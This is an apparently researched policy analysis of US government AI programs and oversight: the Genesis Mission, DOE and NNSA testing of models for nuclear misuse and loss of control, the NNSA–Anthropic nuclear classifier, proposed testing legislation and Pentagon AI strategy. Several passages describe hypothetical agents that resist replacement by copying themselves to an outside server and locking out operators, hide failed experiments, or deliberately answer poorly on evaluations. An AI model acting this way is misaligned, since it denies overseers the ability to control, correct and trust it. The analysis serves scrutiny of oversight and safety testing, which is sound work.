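The order doesn't require the department to publish any of this work, so an unclear entry isn't evidence of a missed deadline. The two entries most relevant to safety are among the unclear ones. The review of robotic laboratories was to cover "technical and operational standards", which might include rules for stopping an experiment that an AI system has started. The March plan was to include cybersecurity measures. In February, Gil said his teams were on track, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department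 to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

The demonstration probably satisfied the order, which required the department only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, subject to available money. It is weaker evidence that the platform is dependable, because a recording shows only that a workflow succeeded at least once, and its makers can choose which attempt to show.

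### FASST and the Genesis order compared

Both plans start with federal data, use supercomputers to train scientific models, and apply the models to national problems. Their largest difference on safety is in their wording about models.

| Subject | FASST, 2024 | Genesis order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Safe, secure and trustworthy models are one of four pillars | Foundation models for particular sciences, with no standard for trusting them |
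| Data | Put the department's data in a form AI can use | The same, with records of where the data came from |
| Computing | Energy-efficient AI supercomputers | Laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing |
| Applications | Breakthroughs in science, energy and security | National challenges, with AI directing some experiments |

The order doesn't use the words "safety", "trustworthy" or "validation". It uses "alignment" only to mean fitting agencies' programs to the administration's priorities, and "control" only in reference to export control. It doesn't discuss models with unintended goals, or what the department should do if people could no longer stop an agent.

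The order is much more detailed on security. Its main provisions are as follows.

- Section 3(b) requires the platform to meet rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity.
- Section 3(d) requires "risk-based cybersecurity measures" in the plan for adding data from other agencies, universities and companies.
- Section 5(c)(iii) requires strict, uniform rules for outsiders who use the data, models and computers, including compliance with privacy and export laws.
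- Section 5(c)(iv) requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators.
- Section 6 requires an annual report on the platform's operation, scientific results and partnerships.

These provisions protect the platform from spies, thieves and careless partners. They would do less to stop an agent from reporting only its best result, because the scientist who started the agent may have passed every background check and the agent may have permission to use every instrument it touches. The annual report covers advances, publications and prototypes, but the order doesn't require it to include errors, withdrawn results or incidents involving agents.

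Some of the security measures could still help. If the platform gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, an agent with the wrong goal can do less harm. Records of where data came from would help scientists trace a false strength measurement to the agent that reported it. The department would have to apply these measures to agents as strictly as to people, but the order's vetting clause covers only users and collaborators.

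FASST would not necessarily have been safer than the Genesis Mission. It promised trustworthy models, but such a promise is a weak safeguard without a test that a model could fail, and nobody knows how strict FASST's tests would have been because the bill didn't pass. The Genesis order also leaves other laws and department rules in place, and several of the 26 challenges add safeguards that the order doesn't mention. But officials seeking money for validation could have cited one of FASST's four pillars, and they have less to cite in the Genesis order.

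### A safety team and a self-improvement team

ModCon has teams called "Safety and Security" and "AI Self Improvement", according to the Department of Energy's slides. In an organization chart from ModCon (2026), these teams are named "AI Security & Safety", led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and "Self-Improving Models", led by Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge.

A display that ModCon (2026) prepared for an AI exhibition includes "safety, security, assurance" and a "self-improving models harness" among the things the consortium intends to deliver. A harness is usually the software that runs a model, gives it tools and collects its results. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes self-improvement as central to the consortium, which it says is "building and deploying self-improving AI models" for science, engineering and energy.

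These descriptions do not specify how far the self-improvement goes. In a modest version, a model predicts the strength of 50 alloys, a robotic laboratory tests them, and the model learns from the results overnight. Its task stays the same, and experiments correct its mistakes. In the ambitious version, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a more capable successor and could pass on an unintended goal.

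Even the modest version complicates validation, because engineers who measured a ratio of 2.4 on Monday have a different model by Friday. If each nightly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error that the automatic checks miss, the chance of at least one such error over 90 nights is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The laboratory could reduce the risk by testing every new version on a set of experiments that the model never learns from, and going back to the previous version if the results get worse.

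Supporters of self-improving models have a reasonable case in the natural sciences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* names structural biology, materials science and quantum research as fields that are ready for them. Experiments in these fields can often show that an update made a model worse, regardless of the model's self-reports. This protection is weaker if an agent also runs and summarizes the experiments, or if the update changed its behavior toward its operators instead of its predictions about materials.

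The organization chart appears to put the safety, evaluation and self-improvement teams in one unit. Hodas leads that unit with Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who also leads evaluation. This should make it easy for the safety team to learn early about a risky design, but it also means that the people responsible for criticizing the products share responsibility for delivering them. DARPA's AI Quantified program avoids this by barring any organization from both developing a theory and evaluating it.

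The safety team is a good sign, since the executive order didn't call for one. Its name could cover protection against hackers, tests for dangerous knowledge, limits on agents, or all of these. The slides and charts don't make clear whether the team can delay a release by the self-improvement team, which matters more than its exact scope.

### Speed, money and the capacity to check

At the December 2025 hearing, members of Congress asked Gil about the dangers of "unbounded" agents and the risk that adversaries might reverse-engineer the mission's models. Gil promised to do "a tremendous amount" to protect the work, but he argued that the country's success depended on moving faster. He said the one way he could see the mission failing was if "we don't move fast enough".

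Gil was more specific about security later, in February 2026, when he said that every part of the mission had included a red team and a blue team "from day one". The red team uses powerful AI to attack the department's systems, and the blue team uses it to defend them. This is valuable practice against foreign hackers, who will have powerful AI of their own. However, the threat Gil described was AI used by an attacker. A red team could also test whether the mission's own agents hide failed experiments or exceed their permissions, and the same staff and software would be useful for those tests.

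Faster methods can also be more trustworthy. A fast surrogate model lets engineers run a calculation thousands of times with slightly different assumptions, which gives them a better estimate of *U* than a few slow simulations would. Robotic laboratories can repeat an experiment more consistently than tired people. Speed and trustworthiness conflict when AI produces claims faster than anyone can test them. If a laboratory can test 20 alloys a month and its models propose 200, it has to trust the models' ranking for the other 180.

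Some groups that campaign for AI safeguards supported the order. MacKenzie, in *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, quotes Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the order as a way for the government to put AI to good use. Supporting it is consistent with concern about dangerous AI, because a public program run by laboratories with a tradition of validation may be a better place for scientific AI than a company rushing to release products.

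Critics have focused on money. They argue in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the administration's research goals are hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies. Gil told Axios that the mission needs more research funding and a bipartisan law to make it last. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

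The dispute matters for trustworthiness because scientists discover wrong results through ordinary research. If one laboratory's AI system predicts that a new alloy will be strong, another laboratory needs staff, furnaces and time to test it. Funding more predictions by cutting these resources would leave more errors undetected, even if every AI model in the program improved.

The mission itself is also short of money. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. In November, a Senate committee's draft recommended at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, roughly a fifth of what the FASST bill would have authorized each year. Congress had not settled the funding by early December,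 and the department was still operating at the previous year's levels.

Outside contributions make up part of the difference. Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, and the mission's partnership consortium had grown from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Donated computing time helps most with training and running models, but it can't fund laboratory work such as tensile tests on metal samples. Gil also told Wilkinson that preparing the department's old data for AI still requires "a huge amount of effort". That preparation affects every later estimate of uncertainty, because a model trained on mislabeled measurements can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about the alloy.

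## Testing models for weapons knowledge and loss of control at the Department of Energy

DOE builds its own AI systems and also tests other people's, mainly to find out whether they could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Companies can't do this well alone because much of what they would need to know is secret. Suppose a company asks a new model 100 questions about weapon design and gets 100 confident answers. The model is dangerous if 90 of them are right but might set a bomb-maker back if 90 are wrong, and the company can't tell which is the case. DOE can't give the company an answer key, because the key would itself help someone build a weapon. But its weapons scientists can read the answers and warn the company without saying which ones were right.

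### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to do harm. If a terrorist asks a chatbot to find the mistake in a bomb design and it does, the chatbot has worked as the user wanted, so making it more accurate would increase the danger.

Loss of control starts with the model's own actions. For example, an agent that maintains a laboratory's computers might learn that its operators plan to replace it, then copy itself to an outside server and lock them out without being asked.

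Misuse and loss of control need different tests. Evaluators test for misuse by pushing a model to give its best answers and having experts grade them. To test for loss of control, they have to find out what a model does without being asked and whether people could stop it, and knowing how warheads work helps little with that.

Misuse and loss of control also overlap. A model's skill at hacking could help a criminal, or help the model itself escape human control. Evaluation awareness also matters for misuse tests, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately answer poorly to hide what it knows.

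### DOE's tasks under Biden

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave DOE 270 days to plan tools and facilities for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop guardrails against these threats.

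The order's definition of a high-risk model included models that could help evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", but DOE's minimum list didn't include this danger. Under the order, companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, including any tests of whether the model could replicate itself.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divided the testing between DOE and the Department of Commerce. DOE would lead evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats and also run evaluations for chemical and biological threats. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations for other threats, including "autonomy, and loss of control", and negotiate on both departments' behalf for access to companies' models. The agreement isn't legally binding and provides no money, and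 either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

In October 2024, a national security memorandum from the White House (2024), NSM-25, set more specific requirements for the nuclear work. It directed NNSA to develop rapid tests that could draw on restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It also required DOE to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and any corrective action needed.

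Evaluators were to test models as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, or further training that might improve their performance. Testing after fine-tuning shows roughly what a thief could do with a stolen model. It might also expose knowledge that the model's original answers concealed, but this is not guaranteed. NSM-25 again left "system autonomy" to the Commerce Department.

A month later, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The announcement lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others, but doesn't mention loss of control.

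### The repeal and the orders of June 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. He also told officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced models, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Much of the testing continued. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than a year, and by May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. The agreement between DOE and Commerce gets its authority from older laws, so revoking the order didn't end it. Unless one side has withdrawn, the agreement runs until August 2029.

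A larger change came on June 2, 2026, with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns hacking and doesn't name DOE. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". NSA's director decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing.

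An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, that White House adviser David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

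The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A test of hacking ability helps estimate how much damage such an agent could do, but it doesn't show whether an agent would attack anyone without instructions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers that already work for the Pentagon.

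A few days after the June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25, including its instructions to NNSA. DOE's tasks under the new memorandum include applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission and helping willing companies protect their models, possibly through joint red-team exercises. The memorandum doesn't repeat the order to test models for nuclear risks, though a classified annex due within 90 days may. NNSA still has its general duty to keep weapons expertise from adversaries.

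The table compares who was responsible for testing companies' models.

| Danger | In late 2024 | After June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | No new public instruction, though the agreement with Commerce may still apply |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce led unclassified tests, and DOE ran both classified and unclassified ones | CAISI and TRAINS, by agreement with developers |
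| Hacking | Commerce for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | NSA decides which models are covered, and CAISI also tests |
| Loss of control | Commerce | Neither June document assigns it to anyone |

NSPM-11 does require AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. This requirement could help with the agent that locked out its operators if a government agency was running the agent, but it doesn't cover a model that a company runs for itself.

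### How NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

The best-documented result of DOE's testing is a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. NNSA and the national laboratories developed it with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. NNSA had been working with the company since April 2024, initially on how to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

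1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
4. Using examples from NNSA, the company generated several hundred artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
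5. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels and suggested improvements, and the two sides repeated the process.

Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using artificial prompts meant that Anthropic didn't have to show users' conversations to the government and NNSA didn't have to reveal its secrets.

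### What 96% accuracy means

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed made up the entire 3.8% of prompts that it mislabeled (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

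The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, which is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. By the same rule as for the drone's landings, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 3/80, or nearly 4%. This matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose a million people ask about them and 100 of those people want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

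Anthropic has since used the classifier on a portion of real conversations, as an experimental addition to its safeguards. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. These prompts are a better test than the artificial ones because nobody wrote them with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

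The classifier's detection rate makes it more useful for deciding whose conversations to review than for blocking answers. If it misses each harmful prompt with a probability of 5.2%, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 times has a 66% chance of getting at least one past it. But the chance that it misses every prompt from someone who tries three times is only about one in 7,000. The classifier's errors probably aren't independent, though, since a user who finds wording that works can use it again.

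The test prompts came from NNSA's examples and the classifier from NNSA's list, so both could omit a dangerous line of questioning that NNSA overlooked. The scores also don't measure what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The red-teaming addressed that question, but Anthropic's announcement gives no results from it.

Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The classifier is a sensible defense against misuse, and other companies would have trouble building one without NNSA's list. It would not help against the agent that copied itself to another server, because that agent might never mention nuclear weapons.

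### A bill to make testing mandatory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to give DOE a much larger role. On September 29, 2025, they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require DOE to set up a testing program for advanced AI within 90 days of becoming law. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second just over three years.

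The main provisions are as follows.

- Developers must take part in the program and give DOE whatever it needs on request, which may include a model's code, training data and weights.
- Nobody may release a covered system without meeting these obligations. The fine is at least $1 million a day.
- DOE must offer classified tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange independent assessments where feasible.
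- DOE must also recommend ways to contain dangerous systems, and help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
- Within 360 days, DOE must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Under the bill, DOE would test for incidents including an adversary's use of AI as a weapon, "loss-of-control" scenarios, and "scheming", in which a system hides its true capabilities or objectives from its operators.

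Its definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes subverting a shutdown mechanism and pursuing unintended goals, but also any behavior contrary to instructions. A chatbot that answers in English when its operator asked for French would qualify. If a model ignored a trivial instruction 1,000 times in testing and tried to disable its off switch once, a simple count would be 1,001 incidents, with no indication that one was serious. DOE would have to report the serious kinds separately for the results to be useful.

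The bill also sets no standard that a model has to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had just tried to deceive its testers, and a bad result would stop the release only if the developer decided to hold the system back. Congress would at least find out, and DOE's plan has to recommend licensing requirements and certification procedures, which could lead to a real power to block a release.

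### Is DOE the right place?

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supported the bill in ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. The White House has warned that regulation could hold back innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Both arguments are about federal oversight in general and would apply equally well to mandatory testing by another department.

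The best argument for having DOE test models is its security and equipment. A frontier model's weights are worth stealing, and the weapons laboratories have guarded valuable secrets for decades. They have cleared staff, classified computers and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. DOE can also judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons better than any other department could.

These advantages matter less for loss of control. Secure computers help in studying a dangerous agent, but weapons physicists have no special knowledge of how to tell whether a model is deceiving them. In 2024, DOE agreed that Commerce should lead that work. CAISI also has working relationships with the main developers. A new program would have to build those relationships while threatening the developers with fines.

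DOE also has a conflict of interest, because the bill would require its officials to police companies whose help the department needs. The Genesis Mission relies on AI companies for models and computing, and Anthropic lists the nuclear classifier among its past projects with DOE while seeking to expand their work together. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason.

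Outsiders also can't check classified tests, so the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about NSA could apply to DOE. Independent assessments would help, but the bill requires them only "to the extent feasible".

It therefore seems better to divide the work, as the two departments did in 2024, than to give all of it to DOE. DOE would judge models' answers to nuclear questions and lend its secure computers, and a body with more experience with AI agents would test for loss of control. The weakness of the 2024 arrangement was that companies could refuse to take part, and Congress could fix that without moving the work to DOE.

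### Congress turns to Commerce

As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since sending it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Later proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft act of June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and have the commerce secretary choose a director to oversee evaluations. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would give similar responsibilities to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the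 commerce secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

DOE could still have a supporting role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that NIST, DOE's laboratories and several other agencies agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies to check the safeguards.

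The proposal is modeled partly on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. A facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Weapons knowledge is harder to measure, but experts can at least grade an AI model's answers. For loss of control, the agencies would first have to agree on what to measure.

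## Whether the agencies treat alignment as reliability engineering

Most DARPA and DOE programs on AI treat safety as making systems perform well or protecting them from misuse and attack. AI Forge is the clear exception. The War Department's separate policy on adopting AI rewards speed so heavily that it is less cautious than reliability engineering usually is.

### Twelve programs and five questions

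For each program, the table shows the harm described in its documents, whether the AI itself can be the adversary, which cases the tests measure, whether the method depends on recovering from a failure, and whether a bad result can stop deployment.

| Program | Harm | AI as adversary | Cases measured | Counts on recovery | Can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Leaving the runway | No | Average, and worst within stated conditions | Yes, a backup takes over | No |
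| ANSR | Failing or abandoning a mission | No | Mission trials, and worst within a specification | Less than Assured Autonomy | No |
| CLARA | Answers nobody can check | No | Average errors, and worst within written rules | Yes, people correct the faulty rule | No |
| AI Quantified | Poor performance that nobody predicted | No | Mostly average | Not addressed | No |
| GARD | An outsider deceiving a model | No | Accuracy under known attacks | Yes, through updated defenses | No |
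| SABER | An outsider making a vehicle fail | No | Performance under attack | Yes, others repair the weaknesses | No |
| XAI | Trusting wrong outputs | No | Average | Yes, a person can reject an output | No |
| In the Moment | Choices that don't fit a person's values | No | Average | Not once the system acts without oversight | No |
| ASIMOV | Unethical use of force | Not directly | A wide range of hard scenarios | Partly, by checking that a weapon can disengage | No |
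| AI Forge | Errors, attacks, and agents with the wrong goals | Yes | Average, and rare catastrophes | Partly, by confining and correcting agents | No |
| Genesis Mission | Wrong results and security breaches | Not in the order | Varies by project | Yes, through further experiments | Varies, and one challenge requires human approval |
| DOE's nuclear tests | People misusing weapons knowledge | No | The worst answers a red team can get | No | No, developers decide |

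The column on whether a program treats the AI as an adversary is the most informative, because reliability engineers and researchers who fear catastrophic misalignment disagree most about that question. Only AI Forge gets a plain yes. Its being one of the newest programs is weak evidence that the agencies are changing their minds, because CLARA and the Genesis Mission are about as recent and neither is designed around a system that works against its operators.

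The programs' targets also suggest that the agencies treat alignment as reliability engineering. AI Quantified's theorists have to predict test scores to within 5%, GARD's researchers had to restore lost accuracy, and CLARA's systems may make no more errors than the best existing system. A theory that predicted the surveillance drone's perfect record on the test range would meet AI Quantified's target, even though the drone misbehaves at sea.

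"Reliability engineering" is still too narrow a label for some of this work. GARD and SABER are security research, and in its nuclear-related tests of AI models, DOE looks for harm from a model that does exactly what its user asked. More accurately, DOE mostly works on accuracy and misuse, and has so far done little about alignment, however it is defined.

### What the agencies spend

The War Department spends far more on using AI than DARPA is known to spend on assuring it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports the largest contract in the table below, a ten-year, $5.6 billion Army award to Salesforce for AI-enabled systems. The annual rates divide each sum evenly over its period.

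| Spending | Sum | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| GARD, request for its last year | $10 million for fiscal 2024 | $10 million |
| SABER, three known awards | $12.6 million over about two years | $6.3 million |
| AI Quantified, Kitware's contract | $3.7 million, if it lasts the program's three years | $1.2 million |
| AI Forge, if it funded five projects at the first round's cap | $7.5 million for one year | $7.5 million |
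| Genesis Mission competition | About $409 million, mostly over three years | $136 million |
| Army contract with Salesforce | $5.6 billion over ten years | $560 million |

The first four rates total $25 million, less than a twentieth of the Salesforce figure. Five AI Forge projects would cost about 0.2% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

These comparisons are rough. The assurance figures come from different years and leave out performers whose contracts aren't public, and the Salesforce sum may be a ceiling that the Army never reaches. Research also normally costs less than buying a product for a whole army. A fairer comparison would be with what the services spend on testing the AI they buy, but there seems to be no public total. The Genesis awards are even harder to classify, because a project on reactor design may include careful validation whose cost isn't listed separately.

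Even a perfect comparison of spending would show only that assurance gets less money than adoption. It wouldn't show which kind of assurance the agencies have in mind, because programs on deceptive agents and on blurry cameras would both count.

### The January memo and "imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth wrote that the department faced greater risks from moving too slowly than from "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. Elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant poor coordination between offices. But the sentence appears in a passage about how quickly the military adopts AI, so it could naturally refer to systems that don't do quite what people intend.

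On that reading, Hegseth recognized misalignment as a risk that he could weigh against delay, like any other defect. He made no exception for misalignment that might lead to loss of control, though someone who thought that possible probably would have. He also wanted the first projects to iterate quickly, "where failure accelerates learning and improvement", which assumes that failures can be recovered from.

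The memo's practical orders matter more than one ambiguous phrase.

- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- Officials must report every month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Decisions about future funding will rest mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission.

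The 30-day rule could leave little time for evaluation. If testers need 45 days and get the model only when the public does, agency staff will already have been using it for 15 days when the results arrive. Basing funding on use is also a problem, because an office that withdrew an agent for deceiving its operators would lower its own score.

Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Taken literally, this meant removing whatever slows testing, which could mean faster tests or fewer of them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Inkstick concludes that the department measures success by adoption and not by reliability or performance. That slightly overstates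 the case, since a system that often failed should do badly on a measure of mission impact, but none of the orders requires anyone to report a failure rate.

In June, the White House took a more balanced position in NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing and makes assurance one of four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. But it also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and to give staff the most advanced models "without delay". *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls the memorandum a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, which is also a fair description.

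NSPM-11's definitions mostly belong to reliability engineering. Reliability means performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances. An AI incident is a loss of performance or data from a malfunction or an attack. It is unclear whether a drone that flies well but pursues the wrong goal would count as an incident. The memorandum does address the risk of losing control of AI systems, but the risk it addresses comes from suppliers. No company may be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it significantly without the government's approval.

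### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon cut the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the services test their weapons in realistic conditions. If the Pentagon were treating alignment as a reliability problem, one would expect it to invest in testing. Project On Government Oversight's *Fact Sheet* explains that operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, as well as whether it meets its technical specifications. For the surveillance drone, such a test would check whether it can return from a real patrol as well as land on the range.

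Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 27, 2025). He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and gave it a week to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 12 times the $25 million in assurance research above, although the office covers every kind of weapon, not only AI.

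GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, counts 89 authorized civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, about half the May 2025 number. The number of programs the office oversees fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. Even so, these figures imply that the number of programs per civilian position rose from 3.0 to 3.8.

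GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs, though the changes had simplified some processes. It asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition path. This matters for AI because the January memo calls for rapid development.

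The office may face more cuts, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The cuts Hegseth ordered are evidence against the idea that the department has chosen reliability engineering as its answer to AI risk, because they leave fewer people to use any better tests that DARPA develops. They are little evidence of how the department views catastrophic misalignment, which Hegseth didn't mention when he ordered them.

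### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, before most of these programs began, and updated it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which is close to a definition of reliability engineering. The directive also requires a review process for such weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has lacked a clear definition.

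NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive, but no revision appears to have been published by early December. The department must also review the directive every year, its first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Officials could use these reviews to add safeguards as systems become more capable, or to remove ones that slow adoption.

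Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops by mistake. He also warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in "hastily fielded systems", and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident. Although Gallego was arguing for more caution, these passages are about errors and attackers, not weapons with goals of their own.

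The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets.

The Senate draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The database and an off switch would help with both faulty sensors and wrong goals. But the draft also tells the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and it assigns the checking of weapons to the testing office that Hegseth cut. The House version is less detailed, and the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law.

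The Pentagon is preparing to field many more autonomous systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first level of readiness by October 1, 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover robotics careers, new legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers instead.

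### Signs of a different view

AI Forge provides the best evidence that the agencies are taking alignment more seriously. DARPA's agenda for it covers agents that deceive their testers and learn goals nobody intended. DARPA seems to be doing more than borrowing alignment terms, because researchers can't solve some of these problems just by making a system more accurate. However, the agenda is limited evidence until DARPA announces awards.

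One term defined in NSPM-11, steerability, goes beyond reliability. It means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers work on. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability, reliability, robustness and controllability as far as their budgets allow. An agency could meet the steerability part by studying the goals that systems learn, or just by making chatbots follow instructions better.

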